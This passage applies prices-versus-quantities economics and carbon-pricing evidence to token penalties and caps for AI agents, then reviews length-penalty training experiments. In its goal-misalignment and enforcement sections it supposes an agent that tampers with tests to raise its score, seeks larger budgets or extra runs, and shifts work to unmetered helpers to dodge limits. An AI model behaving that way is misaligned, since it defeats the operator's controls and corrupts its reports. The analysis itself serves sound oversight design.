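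Suppose the operator in the standing example sets a cap of 32 thousand tokens, with a price floor of 31 cents and a ceiling of 41 cents per thousand. Raising the price from the floor to the ceiling reduces the agent's use by only 5 thousand tokens. If θ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the price falls between the two limits on 38 percent of tasks. If the standard deviation is 40 cents, this happens on only 10 percent of tasks, and on the others the agent in effect faces a penalty of 31 or 41 cents per thousand. An operator with poor forecasts should therefore choose the two prices at least as carefully as the cap.

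California's experience fits this prediction fairly well. In early 2026 the permit price was $29, about a dollar above the floor. The price does sometimes move further from the floor, and it reached about $42 in 2024, when traders expected a tighter cap. Banking helps explain this, because companies can save permits for later years, so today's price also reflects expectations about those years.

### Taxes in Sweden, British Columbia and Canada

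Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 at 250 kronor per ton and now charges 1,450 kronor. In *Carbon Taxes and CO₂ Emissions*, Julius Andersson (2019) compared Swedish transport emissions with a weighted average of those in similar countries that had no such tax. The carbon tax alone reduced transport emissions by about 6 percent in an average year. Together with a sales tax on fuel that Sweden introduced at nearly the same time, it reduced them by about 11 percent.

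British Columbia introduced a carbon tax of 10 Canadian dollars per ton in 2008, raised it to 30 dollars by 2012 and then froze it for almost six years. Murray and Rivers (2015), in *British Columbia's Revenue-Neutral Carbon Tax*, reviewed studies that estimated the tax had cut emissions by 5 to 15 percent. Felix Pretis (2022), in *Does a Carbon Tax Reduce CO2 Emissions?*, found that it cut transport emissions by about 5 percent but had no statistically significant effect on the province's total emissions. The tax was probably too low for its effect on the total to be distinguishable from ordinary variation.

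The federal government introduced its own fuel charge in 2019 in provinces without a comparable policy. The rate rose from 20 to 80 Canadian dollars per ton by 2024, and the government returned about 90 percent of the money to households and small businesses. Even so, the charge became very unpopular. The government set the rate to zero on April 1, 2025, and British Columbia ended its tax the same day. Both kept their charges on large industrial polluters, which now face a price of 95 Canadian dollars per ton.

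Global revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20 percent in 2025, to $27 billion, while revenue from carbon markets rose by 13 percent, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

Many carbon taxes are too low to change much. Japan's applies to about 80 percent of the country's emissions but is only $2 per ton, and Poland's rounds to $0. In the running example, a penalty of 2 cents reduces the agent's use by 1 thousand tokens, from 50 to 49 thousand, although the best reduction is 18 thousand.

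But the response to a price also depends on the slope of marginal value. Swedish drivers had few good substitutes for gasoline, so even a high tax reduced their emissions only moderately. Power companies can often switch from coal to gas in existing plants, so a low price may have a large effect. Likewise, a small penalty may be enough to reduce an agent's resource use if it can look up stored results instead of repeating a search, but not if it has no way to do the work with fewer resources.

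### Measured effects on emissions

The broadest comparison, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024), combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and markets. At least 17 of these policies reduced emissions, by between 5 and 21 percent. The estimated reductions were about 5 percent for British Columbia's tax, 7 percent for the European market and 21 percent for the northeastern states' market. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish large effects more often than small ones, lowers the overall range to 4 to 15 percent.

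An earlier review, Jessica Green's *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (2021), examined 37 studies and found reductions that look smaller, mostly 0 to 2 percent a year. The two reviews' results are closer than they seem, because Green's figures are annual and a reduction of 1 percent a year adds up to almost 10 percent over a decade. Neither review captures the effect of the high European prices of recent years. *Carbon pricing works*, a statement about the 2024 review from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), acknowledges this gap.

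Studies of individual plants and companies provide stronger evidence about the European market. It covers only installations above a certain size, so researchers can compare these with similar ones that are just too small. *The Joint Impact of the European Union Emissions Trading System on Carbon Emissions and Economic Performance* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2023) used this comparison in four countries and found that the market reduced emissions by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, with no significant loss of profits or jobs. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) found a reduction of 14 to 16 percent among French manufacturers.

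These reductions occurred while the market had too many permits. The price was above zero for most of the period, and companies may have expected it to rise. A loose cap with trading and banking can therefore still have some effect, unlike a loose cap on a single agent.

### Type of limit or strictness?

Green found that taxes had done better than markets, but the largest reduction in the 2024 review came from a market. Neither result shows which type of limit is better, because the taxes and markets studied also differed in strictness, industries covered and other policies in force. The northeastern market, for example, covered only power plants and operated while cheap shale gas was already replacing coal. Researchers try to adjust for such differences, but they can't observe the same states under an equally strict tax.

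Switzerland has both a carbon tax and a carbon market, but the market covers large industrial plants and the tax mostly covers heating fuel. ICAP reports that an outside evaluation found the market had little effect on emissions. Any difference between the market's effect and the tax's could be due to the kind of polluter as well as the type of limit.

The plant-level studies don't isolate the effect of choosing a cap over a tax either. They compare plants in a carbon market with plants outside it, so they measure the effect of having that cap instead of no limit. To isolate the effect of the type of limit, a government would have to randomly assign similar plants to a tax or a cap that was equally strict on average.

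Even that experiment would not measure Δ if it recorded only emissions. In the running example, the agent uses 32 thousand tokens on average under both the penalty and the cap, so a study of average use would find no difference between them. The advantage of one over the other depends on which tasks receive the tokens and how much harm the tokens do there. A government rarely knows how much each ton of emissions is worth to the company that emits it, but an operator can measure both value and harm by randomly assigning tasks to the penalty or the cap.

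### Emissions that move to where there is no limit

A limit in one place can push emissions to another, which economists call leakage. *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that the northeastern market reduced coal-fired generation in the member states and increased gas-fired generation in the surrounding region. Moving a factory is harder than importing electricity from a neighboring state, and Colmer and colleagues found no sign that French manufacturers had shifted emissions to unregulated companies.

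The lack of leakage from European factories may be partly due to the free permits they received. Such permits are still the main way governments shield companies from foreign competitors that don't pay a carbon price. The European Union is gradually replacing them with a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports. This charge took full effect in January 2026, although importers don't have to hand over their first certificates until September 2027.

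A price on tokens, like a price on carbon, can shift activity to where it isn't counted. The agent may make more tool calls instead, or pass work to a second model that the software doesn't meter. Competition from abroad has no counterpart when there is only one operator and one agent.

In the running example with marginal harm at 4 + q cents, a penalty of 36 cents reduces use by 18 thousand tokens and raises the net benefit by $4.86. Suppose the agent shifts half of those 18 thousand tokens to an unmetered model. If they do the same harm there, the penalty still raises the net benefit by $3.65, because the 9 thousand tokens it eliminates had the lowest value and did the most harm. If the shifted work does twice as much harm, the gain disappears entirely, which could easily happen if the agent replaces reading with changes to live systems.

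A cap on tokens creates the same incentive, because once the cap binds, the agent gains by switching to a resource that isn't counted. So the operator should meter all the resources that can replace each other before deciding how to limit any of them. If it can't meter them all, it should start with the one whose use does the most harm.

According to ICAP, about half of all carbon markets limit emissions per unit of output instead of total emissions. Total emissions in these markets can therefore still rise if output grows. These markets cover about three-quarters of all emissions under trading. They include China's national market, the largest, which the government plans to move to a fixed total. A limit on tokens per task has the same weakness if the agent can start more tasks or split one task into several.

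### How taxes and markets converge

The difference between a tax and a market is often smaller in practice than in Weitzman's model. Stavins argued in a 2019 review that the two are ends of a continuum. Governments put floors and ceilings on permit prices, which makes markets more like taxes, and they adjust taxes to meet emissions targets, which makes taxes more like markets. Stavins concluded that the details of a policy's design may matter more than the choice between the two.

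Some policies that governments call markets are close to taxes. In its national market, Austria sells permits for heating and transport fuels at a fixed price of €55, with no trading to change it. Germany also started its market with fixed prices, then prepared to hold auctions within a price range. Britain's market has a minimum auction price of £22, and power plants also pay a carbon tax of £18.

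The European Union is also moving in this direction with its second carbon market, which covers buildings and road transport and is due to start in 2028. If the permit price rises above €45 in 2020 euros, the market's reserve will release 40 million extra permits at a time instead of the 20 million originally planned, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). In 2014 the Commission decided against this kind of price trigger for the first market.

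Switzerland's carbon tax works partly like a cap, because the law set emissions targets for certain years and raised the tax automatically when the country missed them. The rate rose in steps from 12 francs per ton in 2008 to 120 francs in 2022. An operator could similarly raise a penalty whenever average resource use exceeds a target, as CLAUSE does during training.

A fixed cap and a tax have different effects when something else reduces emissions. Under a binding cap, a subsidy for wind power lowers the permit price and lets other companies emit more, so total emissions stay the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Under a tax, the subsidy reduces total emissions. The European carbon market falls between the two, because its reserve may cancel some of the permits that the subsidy frees.

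The same thing can happen in a fleet of agents. Suppose a better search tool saves one agent 500 tokens. Under a shared cap, the other agents use those tokens, which adds value but doesn't reduce harm. Under a common penalty, the others have no reason to use more, and total use falls by 500 tokens. An operator that introduces better tools to reduce crowding should lower the shared cap at the same time.

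### Revisions and politics

Every policy in the table has changed since it began, and some of the changes corrected mistakes. The northeastern states lowered their cap after emissions turned out to be far below it, and the European Union created a reserve after the recession. An operator also sets limits from forecasts, and can make similar corrections as it learns from the results.

Governments made other changes in response to voters and industry. Canada's fuel charge ended because it was unpopular, and no one could have predicted that from the slope rule. Saskatchewan paused its industrial carbon price in 2025 because of the cost of tariffs, and Pennsylvania's legislature formally withdrew from the northeastern market as part of a budget deal. California, by contrast, extended its market to 2045.

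The European reserve shows how the two kinds of revision can mix. In April 2026, when the reserve had already canceled more than 3 billion permits, the Commission proposed ending the cancellations as part of its response to high energy prices. In October, member states and Parliament agreed instead to keep the cancellations but raise the number of permits the reserve can hold from 400 million to 700 million, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on November 24 by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

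A larger reserve could be useful if permits become scarce in the late 2030s, which was the official reason for the change. The change also gives industry some relief. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) describes a leaked copy of a separate draft compromise, which would give companies more free permits and readmit international credits, one cause of the original surplus. Environmental groups say this compromise could endanger the EU's 2040 target.

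AI agents don't vote or lobby, and they have no household budgets for a rebate to protect. The end of Canada's carbon charge and the survival of carbon markets are therefore not evidence that caps would limit agents better than penalties. Experience with free permits doesn't carry over to agents either, because free permits mostly determine who pays. These lessons would matter if a government limited the computing power of AI companies, which can lobby for free allowances and threaten to move abroad.

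## What the economic model assumes about the agent

A company that pays a carbon tax usually has a good idea of what another ton of emissions is worth to it, and it loses money if it is wrong. Weitzman assumes that at any given price, the producer chooses the output that maximizes its profit. He doesn't assume that anyone, even the engineers closest to production, knows the costs in advance, but a firm that faces a fixed price can find its best output by trial and error.

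An AI agent may get no such practice. It has to judge within a single run whether another thousand tokens will be worth the 36-cent charge, and the operator bears the consequences of its mistakes. The penalty's advantage over a cap comes entirely from letting the agent act on what it knows about θ, so that advantage depends on how much the agent knows.

### Errors in the agent's estimate of value

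Weitzman's nearest case is the uncertain response to a price described earlier, but there the firm still maximizes its profit and only the regulator is unsure. The extension worked out here lets the agent itself be wrong. Suppose it believes that marginal value is

p̂ − bx + θ + ε

where ε is an error that averages zero, has variance s² and is independent of θ. Under a penalty of p̂, the agent now sets x to (θ + ε)/b.

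The agent's beliefs don't change what the tokens are really worth, so the change in net benefit is still θx − (b + d)x²/2. The average of θx is still σ²/b, because the error is unrelated to θ. But the average of x² rises to (σ² + s²)/b², since the error adds to the swings in use. The penalty's advantage becomes

Δ = σ²/b − (b + d)(σ² + s²)/(2b²) = [σ²(b − d) − s²(b + d)]/(2b²)

The best penalty is still p̂. The cap's result doesn't change either, as long as the agent still wants to use the whole cap.

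Unlike uncertainty about value, the agent's errors can change the sign of Δ, and they always make the penalty less favorable. The penalty is better only if s², the variance of those errors, is below σ²(b − d)/(b + d). In the running example with d = 0.5, that limit is 60, or a typical error of about 7.7 cents per thousand tokens.

Suppose the error is slightly larger, +8 or −8 cents. On the more rewarding tasks, the best amount is 36 thousand tokens, but the agent uses 41 thousand when it is too optimistic and 33 thousand when it is too pessimistic. On the less rewarding tasks, the best amount is 28 thousand, and it uses 31 or 23 thousand. These errors in token use cost 21.25 cents per task on average. The cap of 32 thousand tokens is always off by 4 thousand, which costs 20 cents per task.

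| Typical error s (cents) | Δ if d = 0 (cents) | Δ if d = 0.5 (cents) | Δ if d = 1 (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 18.75 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0 | −12.5 | −25 |
| 20 | −75 | −106.25 | −137.5 |

A penalty works best when the harm curve is flat, but even then it outperforms a cap only if the agent's errors vary less than the true values do. Language models misjudge their own work, and researchers have measured some of these errors.

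A shared cap with trading depends on the same assumption, because tokens go to the agents that believe they need them most. For the fleet of ten agents, an error variance of 60 reduces the gain from trading from 22.5 to 9 cents. If the errors vary more than the true values, trading is worse than separate caps.

### Testing the agent's estimates

An operator can test the estimates by extending the trial described earlier, in which some capped runs continue for another thousand tokens. Before each extension, the agent states what it expects the tokens to add, and the operator later scores what they did add. Let β be the average rise in actual value when the agent's estimate is one cent higher. The penalty is better if

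β > (b + d)/(2b)

With d at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.625. So if the agent's estimates for two tasks differ by 10 cents, the true values have to differ by more than 6.25 cents on average. This test works even if the errors are not independent of θ, but it assumes that the agent acts on the estimate it states. The operator can check that assumption by running some tasks under a trial penalty and looking at where the agent stops.

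For a well-calibrated agent, β is 1 and the condition becomes b > d, which is Weitzman's rule. Such an agent still makes errors, but it discounts its first impressions according to how reliable they are. If those impressions have an error variance of 60, the agent should count only 62.5 percent of any difference they show from the average task. The penalty is then 11.7 cents better than the cap, whereas the two limits tie for an agent that takes the same impressions at face value.

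The operator can also discount the agent's estimates for it by making the charge rise with use. Kaplow and Shavell argue for a charge that follows the harm curve, but they assume that the firm knows its own costs. Here that charge rises by 0.5 cents per thousand tokens, and with errors of 8 cents in the agent's estimates, the loss is 12.8 cents per task. If the charge rises by 2.1 cents per thousand instead, the loss is only 7.8 cents, because the agent responds less to its own estimates. The worse the estimates are, the more steeply the charge should rise, until it is in effect a cap. More simply, the operator can keep the flat penalty and add a cap of 36,000 tokens, which cuts the loss from 21.25 to 13.4 cents by stopping the most overoptimistic runs.

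### When the agent's goals differ from the operator's

An agent with the wrong goals raises the same problem as one with poor estimates, because both act on a marginal value that differs from the operator's. But the errors caused by wrong goals may not be random.

A constant difference is the easiest to correct. If the agent overvalues every thousand tokens by 10 cents, it uses 37 thousand tokens on average instead of 32 thousand, and the loss rises by 31.25 cents per task. The operator can see that use is above plan and raise the penalty to 46 cents, which removes the extra loss.

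Differences that appear only on some tasks are harder to correct. Suppose an agent is scored on passing software tests, and on one task in ten it finds that it can keep raising its score by tampering with the tests. Tokens on those tasks seem worth 40 cents per thousand more to the agent than to the operator, so it uses 20 thousand more of them. With d at 0.5, the cap is better than the penalty by 31.25 cents per task. Raising the penalty to 40 cents brings average use back to 32 thousand tokens, but the cap is still better by 26.25 cents. The higher penalty discourages honest work on the other nine tasks, and the agent still uses too many tokens on the tenth. The cap limits how many tokens the agent can use for tampering, but doesn't stop it from tampering.

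The agent may also overvalue tokens on the runs that do the most harm. If it overvalues them by 8 cents where marginal harm is 6 cents above average, and undervalues them by 8 cents where marginal harm is 6 cents below average, the penalty loses another 24 cents per task. This is the covariance problem again, although here the true value of the task may be unrelated to harm.

A penalty affects an agent's behavior only if the agent's objective gives it weight. An agent that ignores the penalty uses 50 thousand tokens on an average task, however high the penalty is. If the weight varies between runs, so that the agent treats a 36-cent penalty as 26 cents on some and 46 on others, the effect is the same as a 10-cent error in its estimate of value, and the cap is better than the penalty by 12.5 cents.

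Software outside the agent enforces a cap by refusing further calls once the limit is reached, whatever the agent's goals or beliefs. Microsoft keeps language models out of TokenOps's enforcement steps so that the system being controlled doesn't decide whether to stop itself. It compares this design to CaMeL, a 2025 defense that also puts ordinary, predictable code around the model, in that case to protect against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

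A fixed penalty may hardly matter to an agent that sees very large stakes. If it expects to gain $500 by continuing, it would pay 36 cents per thousand tokens for more than a million tokens. A binding cap can give an agent a reason to seek more resources, for example by asking for a larger budget or starting another run.

### Monitoring and enforcement

Weitzman's example of a limit that needs only a pass-fail check is an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby water. Nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

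Token use is easy to measure because the provider already counts every token for billing, and the same count can be used for a penalty or a cap. The harm from side effects is harder to measure. An operator can quickly check whether an agent has permission to change live records, but working out the harm from each change could take days.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that such differences in enforcement cost explain why governments so often choose quantity limits over taxes. Suppose a town wants fewer liquor sales on Sundays. If it taxes them, a shop can record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books to find out. If the town bans them, anyone who walks past an open shop can report it.

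In their model, an enforcer gains A from each conviction. Proving a violation costs c under either rule, but discovering an unpaid tax costs a further K, while discovering a broken ban costs nothing. There are three cases:

- If A is above K + c, the tax is enforceable and gives the best result, because only firms whose output is worth more than its harm stay in business.
- If A is between c and K + c, only the ban is enforceable. It closes useful firms along with harmful ones, but in the model this is still better than letting every firm operate untaxed.
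- If A is below c, neither rule works.

For tokens, K is close to zero, so this argument gives an operator little reason to prefer a cap. The argument matters more if the operator wants to charge for harm that someone has to investigate. In the running example with d at 0.5, a reviewer whose time costs 20 cents per task would more than cancel the penalty's 18.75-cent advantage.

Juan-Pablo Montero studied what happens when some firms cheat. In Montero (1999), *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement*, quantities are always better if the two slopes are equal, whereas in Weitzman's model the two limits tie. A later paper, Montero (2004), *Markets for Environmental Protection*, explains why. The regulator inspects a random fraction φ of the firms that report compliance. A firm that it catches cheating pays a fine and has to comply in the next period. At any time, a share γ = φ/(1 +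 φ) of the firms that would rather cheat are complying. In the agent's terms, Montero's formula is

Δ = γσ²[b − (2 − γ)d]/(2b²)

Harm counts for more than it does in Weitzman's formula because γ is below 1. If the regulator inspects one firm in four, γ is 0.2 and the penalty is better only if b is more than 1.8 times d. If b is 2 and d is 1.2, Δ falls from 10 cents under full enforcement to −0.4 cents at this inspection rate.

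The reason is that more firms cheat when cutting pollution turns out to be expensive, so emissions rise just when the cap is too tight. Montero compares the result to Roberts and Spence's mixture of permits, fees and subsidies.

An agent under a metered cap can't cheat in this way, so its cap stays hard. Montero's result applies better to a government that relies on AI companies to report their own computing. *Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities* is about agreements between countries, but its case is closer to the agent's. It assumes that quantities are enforced more strictly than prices, and shows that choosing by the slopes alone can be a mistake when this is so. For an agent, the metering software determines how strictly the cap is enforced, while a penalty works only to the extent that training has made the agent respond to it.

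### Work that moves to uncounted resources

Simple limits are easy to enforce but also easy to get around. Glaeser and Shleifer note that when Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts. An agent can similarly get around a token limit by using helper agents, which has the same effect as leakage from a regional carbon market.

Suppose an agent needs 2,000 tokens to read a file. It could instead ask a helper for a summary, which takes only 200 of its own tokens but 3,000 of the helper's. If the operator charges 36 cents per thousand tokens for the main agent alone, reading the file costs the agent 72 cents and delegating costs it 7 cents. But if every thousand tokens does 36 cents of harm, delegating raises the harm per file from 72 cents to $1.15, because it uses 3,200 tokens in total.

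A cap of 32 thousand tokens has the same flaw. The agent could read 16 files itself, or delegate 160 to helpers that use 480 thousand tokens in total. Under the penalty, it would at least skip files worth less than 7 cents. If the operator also counts the helpers' tokens, the agent does better to read the files itself under either limit.

The two limits also differ in when they push the agent toward substitutes. Under the penalty, avoiding a thousand counted tokens always saves the agent 36 cents. Under the cap, the saving equals the shadow price, which is 46 cents on the more rewarding tasks and 26 cents on the others. Suppose an unmetered tool can replace tokens, but its results are worse by 40 cents per thousand tokens replaced. The agent never uses the tool under the penalty, but under the cap it uses the tool on the more rewarding tasks to replace 3,000 tokens. An operator with a cap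 should therefore look for substitution mainly on its most valuable tasks.

Many existing tools count the wrong unit for this purpose. According to Microsoft, most cost-control services set budgets for an access key, a user or a team, so they can't link requests from the same run, especially if it uses several keys. Other software limits the number of steps, but a single step that involves long reasoning can use thousands of tokens. Microsoft therefore labels every call, including those made by helpers, with the run it belongs to, and sets separate limits on repeated steps, simultaneous calls and the size of tool results.

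The same difficulty affects proposals to tax AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen 2026) points out that utilities already measure a data center's electricity and water, but that separating AI use from other use is much harder. The choice of what to tax also changes how companies respond. A tax on electricity encourages them to use less, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier demand. Either could lead them to move computing to places with lower taxes.

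People's time is one uncounted resource. Bellio (2026), in *The Price of AI Is Not the Cost of AI*, describes a coding assistant that reaches its token cap just before it finds a usable fix. The AI bill falls, but a developer has to finish the job, and the company may spend more in total. If the fix would have saved ten minutes of work at $60 an hour, stopping the agent cost $10. In the running example, another thousand tokens would have done only about 36 cents of harm. An operator that compares only token bills will set its caps too low.

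### How companies ration AI among their own staff

Weitzman thought that if prices were generally better than quantities, competition would have led many companies to use them to run their own divisions, yet almost none did. How companies now budget their employees' use of AI provides a new test of this idea, because they are choosing limits for a resource that was new to most of them.

Most of the limits in the news are caps. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart had restricted employees' AI use by June 2026. Microsoft set limits in August (Moore, 2026, *Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for*), and Apple had lowered an existing cap by early November (Tilo, 2026, *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*).

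Uber, for example, used up its annual AI budget in four months. It now allows each employee $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, and spending on one tool doesn't count toward the limit on another (Bloomberg, 2026, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*), so an employee with two tools can spend $3,000 a month. Employees can exceed the cap with permission, American Bazaar reports, so a manager's judgment partly takes the place of a price.

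Several of these companies had previously rewarded use. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). In the model, these rewards were a negative penalty, encouraging people to use tokens beyond the point where they were worth anything. Amazon dropped its ranking after finding that employees were using computing power just to raise their rank, according to Zhang Yaqi (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Employees clearly responded to the incentive, but it rewarded the amount they used rather than the value of what they produced.

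Prices inside companies are also more common than Weitzman's remark suggests. A survey by CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud costs, found that 87 percent of organizations assign budgets for cloud computing and 64 percent charge departments for what they use, up from 45 percent a year earlier. These charges cover cloud costs in general, not only AI, and most departments that pay them probably have a fixed budget too. The charges give a weaker incentive than the prices in Weitzman's model, because a department may not be able to keep the money it saves.

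Accenture reportedly combines a cap with a price. According to a leaked memo, the company would pay centrally for $29 of Claude use per person per month, and any further use would need authorization and be charged to project budgets (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). Accenture denies that the $29 is a firm limit. If a project manager can approve more use whenever it is worth the cost, the arrangement is closer to a price than to a cap. Databricks set no cap on its engineers' AI budgets, according to Zhang.

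The slope rule alone doesn't explain why caps are so popular. If a company's main concern is its bill, each token does the same harm, so a price should work better than a cap. But employees spend the company's money, so they have no personal stake in the price of a token unless someone charges it to a budget they care about.

Companies may also doubt that anyone knows what the tokens are worth. In the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026), a survey of people who manage technology spending, 98 percent of respondents said they manage AI spending, up from 31 percent two years earlier. They listed the value of AI among the things they find hardest to determine. One raised the question of whether a company's AI is providing value, and the answer was that "no one can answer that question yet." A company that doesn't know what its tokens are worth can't estimate s², but a cap at least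 keeps its bill predictable while it finds out.

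## Experiments with penalties and caps on language models

Researchers have begun to measure some of what a company would need to know to set these limits, such as how many problems a model fails to solve when it uses fewer tokens. Some experiments reward short answers during training, but the trained model can still write long ones. Others limit a trained model during use, by stopping it partway through its work or telling it what the work costs.

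The experiments measure solved problems, tokens and tool calls, but not crowding or damage to live systems. They therefore help an operator estimate the slope of marginal value and the errors in an agent's judgment, but not the slope of marginal harm. Most of the models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the models companies now use as agents.

### Where a length penalty makes a model stop

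In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each training problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ from the score for each token. If Acc(L) is the model's chance of answering correctly with L tokens, its expected score is

Acc(L) − λL

and the best length is the one at which

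Acc′(L) = λ

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) derive this condition in *Not All Tokens Matter*. The standing agent follows the same rule when it stops once another thousand tokens are worth 36 cents, except that the condition has accuracy in place of task value.

Suppose that at 4,000 tokens, accuracy is rising by 10 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, and that this rate halves with every additional 2,000 tokens. If the penalty is equivalent to 2.5 points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens, the model does best to stop at 8,000 tokens, which loses about 7 points of accuracy that longer answers would have added. If the penalty is twice as high, the model does best to stop at 6,000 tokens, and the loss is about 14 points.

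Liu, Cao and colleagues treat this lost accuracy as a flaw, since any fixed penalty stops the model before its accuracy levels off. For an operator, it is a flaw only if the penalty exceeds the harm the tokens do. But a fixed penalty can interfere with learning, because a model that has to be brief from the start may never learn methods that need longer reasoning. Their system, BINGO, therefore rewards extra reasoning in wrong answers while training accuracy is still rising, and penalizes it at a growing rate once accuracy levels off. Their proof that a changing penalty does at least as well as a fixed one assumes diminishing returns, although they describe accuracy as S-shaped.

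BINGO also penalizes filler more than useful reasoning, using a separate model to tell them apart. On 100 human-labeled samples, that model identified 92 percent of the useful tokens, and about 80 percent of the tokens it marked as useful had been labeled that way. The heavier penalty on filler corrects for the language model's poor selection of tokens. It doesn't reflect greater harm, because a filler token costs the operator as much as a useful one.

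### Cutting answers off during training

A simpler method is to cut each training answer off at a maximum length and score it as wrong if it hasn't finished. Tokens below the limit carry no penalty, and a longer answer can't earn a reward however good it would have been.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared this cut-off with other length rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The results below come from versions that ended up with similar average lengths. The averages also include two other sets of competition problems.

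| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH tokens | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.9 | 10,177 | 83.9 | 5,042 | 28.9 | 15,956 |
| Cut-off at 8,192 tokens | 55.3 | 2,915 | 81.8 | 1,795 | 24.8 | 4,465 |
| Charge for above-average length | 54.7 | 3,085 | 78.1 | 1,135 | 28.1 | 5,628 |
| Bonus for correct answers within 2,048 tokens | 57.1 | 2,895 | 83.6 | 1,913 | 29.2 | 4,815 |

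The cut-off reduced token use by 71 percent and average accuracy by only 1.6 points, but accuracy on AIME, the hardest test, fell by 4.1 points. More than 75 percent of the original model's AIME answers were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15 percent of its MATH answers, so the limit mostly affected the questions that needed long reasoning. A cut-off at 4,096 tokens lowered AIME accuracy by 9.7 points.

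Compared with the cut-off, the charge left more tokens for AIME and fewer for MATH, and accuracy rose on AIME and fell on MATH. A common price should shift tokens to harder questions in this way, but it should also raise the total number of correct answers. Average accuracy was instead slightly lower than with the cut-off.

One likely reason is that this was not a common price, because the penalty depends on how many standard deviations an answer's length is from the average for the same question. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens for an easy question and 5,000 for a hard one, an extra token near the average raises the penalty ten times as much on the easy question. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also found that models exploited the penalty by writing overly short answers, especially to simple questions. Early in training, their accuracy fell while their total reward rose.

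The penalty was also hard to adjust. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues halved its weight from 0.1 to 0.05, average answer length fell from 3,402 to 2,798 tokens, although a weaker penalty should have made answers longer. Each weight was tested in a single training run, so chance may explain the result. An operator would still need to measure each penalty's effect instead of relying on the formula.

### A bonus for staying under the target

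The bonus in the last row of the table is a method that Liu, Zhou and colleagues call LASER. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −0.5. A correct answer within the target length scores another 0.5. The model can go far beyond the target without being cut off, and losing the bonus is in effect a fixed penalty for doing so.

Suppose the model has a chance s of being right with a short answer and l with a long one. Its expected scores are

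short: 1.5s − 0.5(1 − s) = 2s − 0.5

long: l − 0.5(1 − l) = 1.5l − 0.5

The long answer is better if its chance of being correct, l, is more than four-thirds of the short answer's chance, s. If the model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem briefly, it should continue when more reasoning would raise that chance above 40 percent. A cut-off would never reward the model for continuing. This is probably why the bonus did better on AIME at nearly the same average length. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

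LASER-D, an extension of this method, sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions and revises them during training. It reached 60.3 percent average accuracy with 3,520 tokens, while a single target of 8,192 tokens reached 60.2 percent with 4,509. Separate targets therefore used about a fifth fewer tokens at nearly the same accuracy, because a question's difficulty gives some information about θ.

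The gains were smaller for a larger model. A variant of LASER-D cut the token use of a 32-billion-parameter model by 38 percent, but average accuracy fell by about one point. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that their training problems were too easy to improve this model further.

### How better training changes the effect of a cut-off

The losses under a cut-off may come from the training method as well as the limit itself. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same problems with a cut-off of 4,000 tokens. The model's average response length fell by 77 percent, to 2,466 tokens, while its AIME accuracy rose from 29.8 to 34.4 percent. In the LASER study, a cut-off of almost the same length had reduced AIME accuracy to 19.2 percent.

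In DLER, Liu, Dong and colleagues changed three parts of the usual training method. One is the scoring, which rates each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question and divides by the spread of those scores. Cut-offs make this spread unreliable, so DLER uses the spread across the whole batch of questions. Another is the limit on how much one update can change the probability of a word. This limit mostly restricted words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively," which often begin a new line of reasoning, so DLER loosens it.

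DLER's third change is to replace questions on which the model's 16 attempts all fail or all succeed, because these give no basis for preferring one attempt over another. At the start of training, all 16 failed on nearly half the questions, mostly because the attempts were too long. Later, all 16 succeeded on close to 40 percent, and these easy questions pushed the model toward answers of about 2,000 tokens, even though it could use 4,000.

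A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way used 69 percent fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate on all five tests. Most of the reduction came from failed attempts. On AIME, the average length of its wrong answers fell from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and that of its correct answers fell from 245 to 108. Training with a cut-off can reduce unproductive reasoning much more than productive reasoning, at least on mathematics problems.

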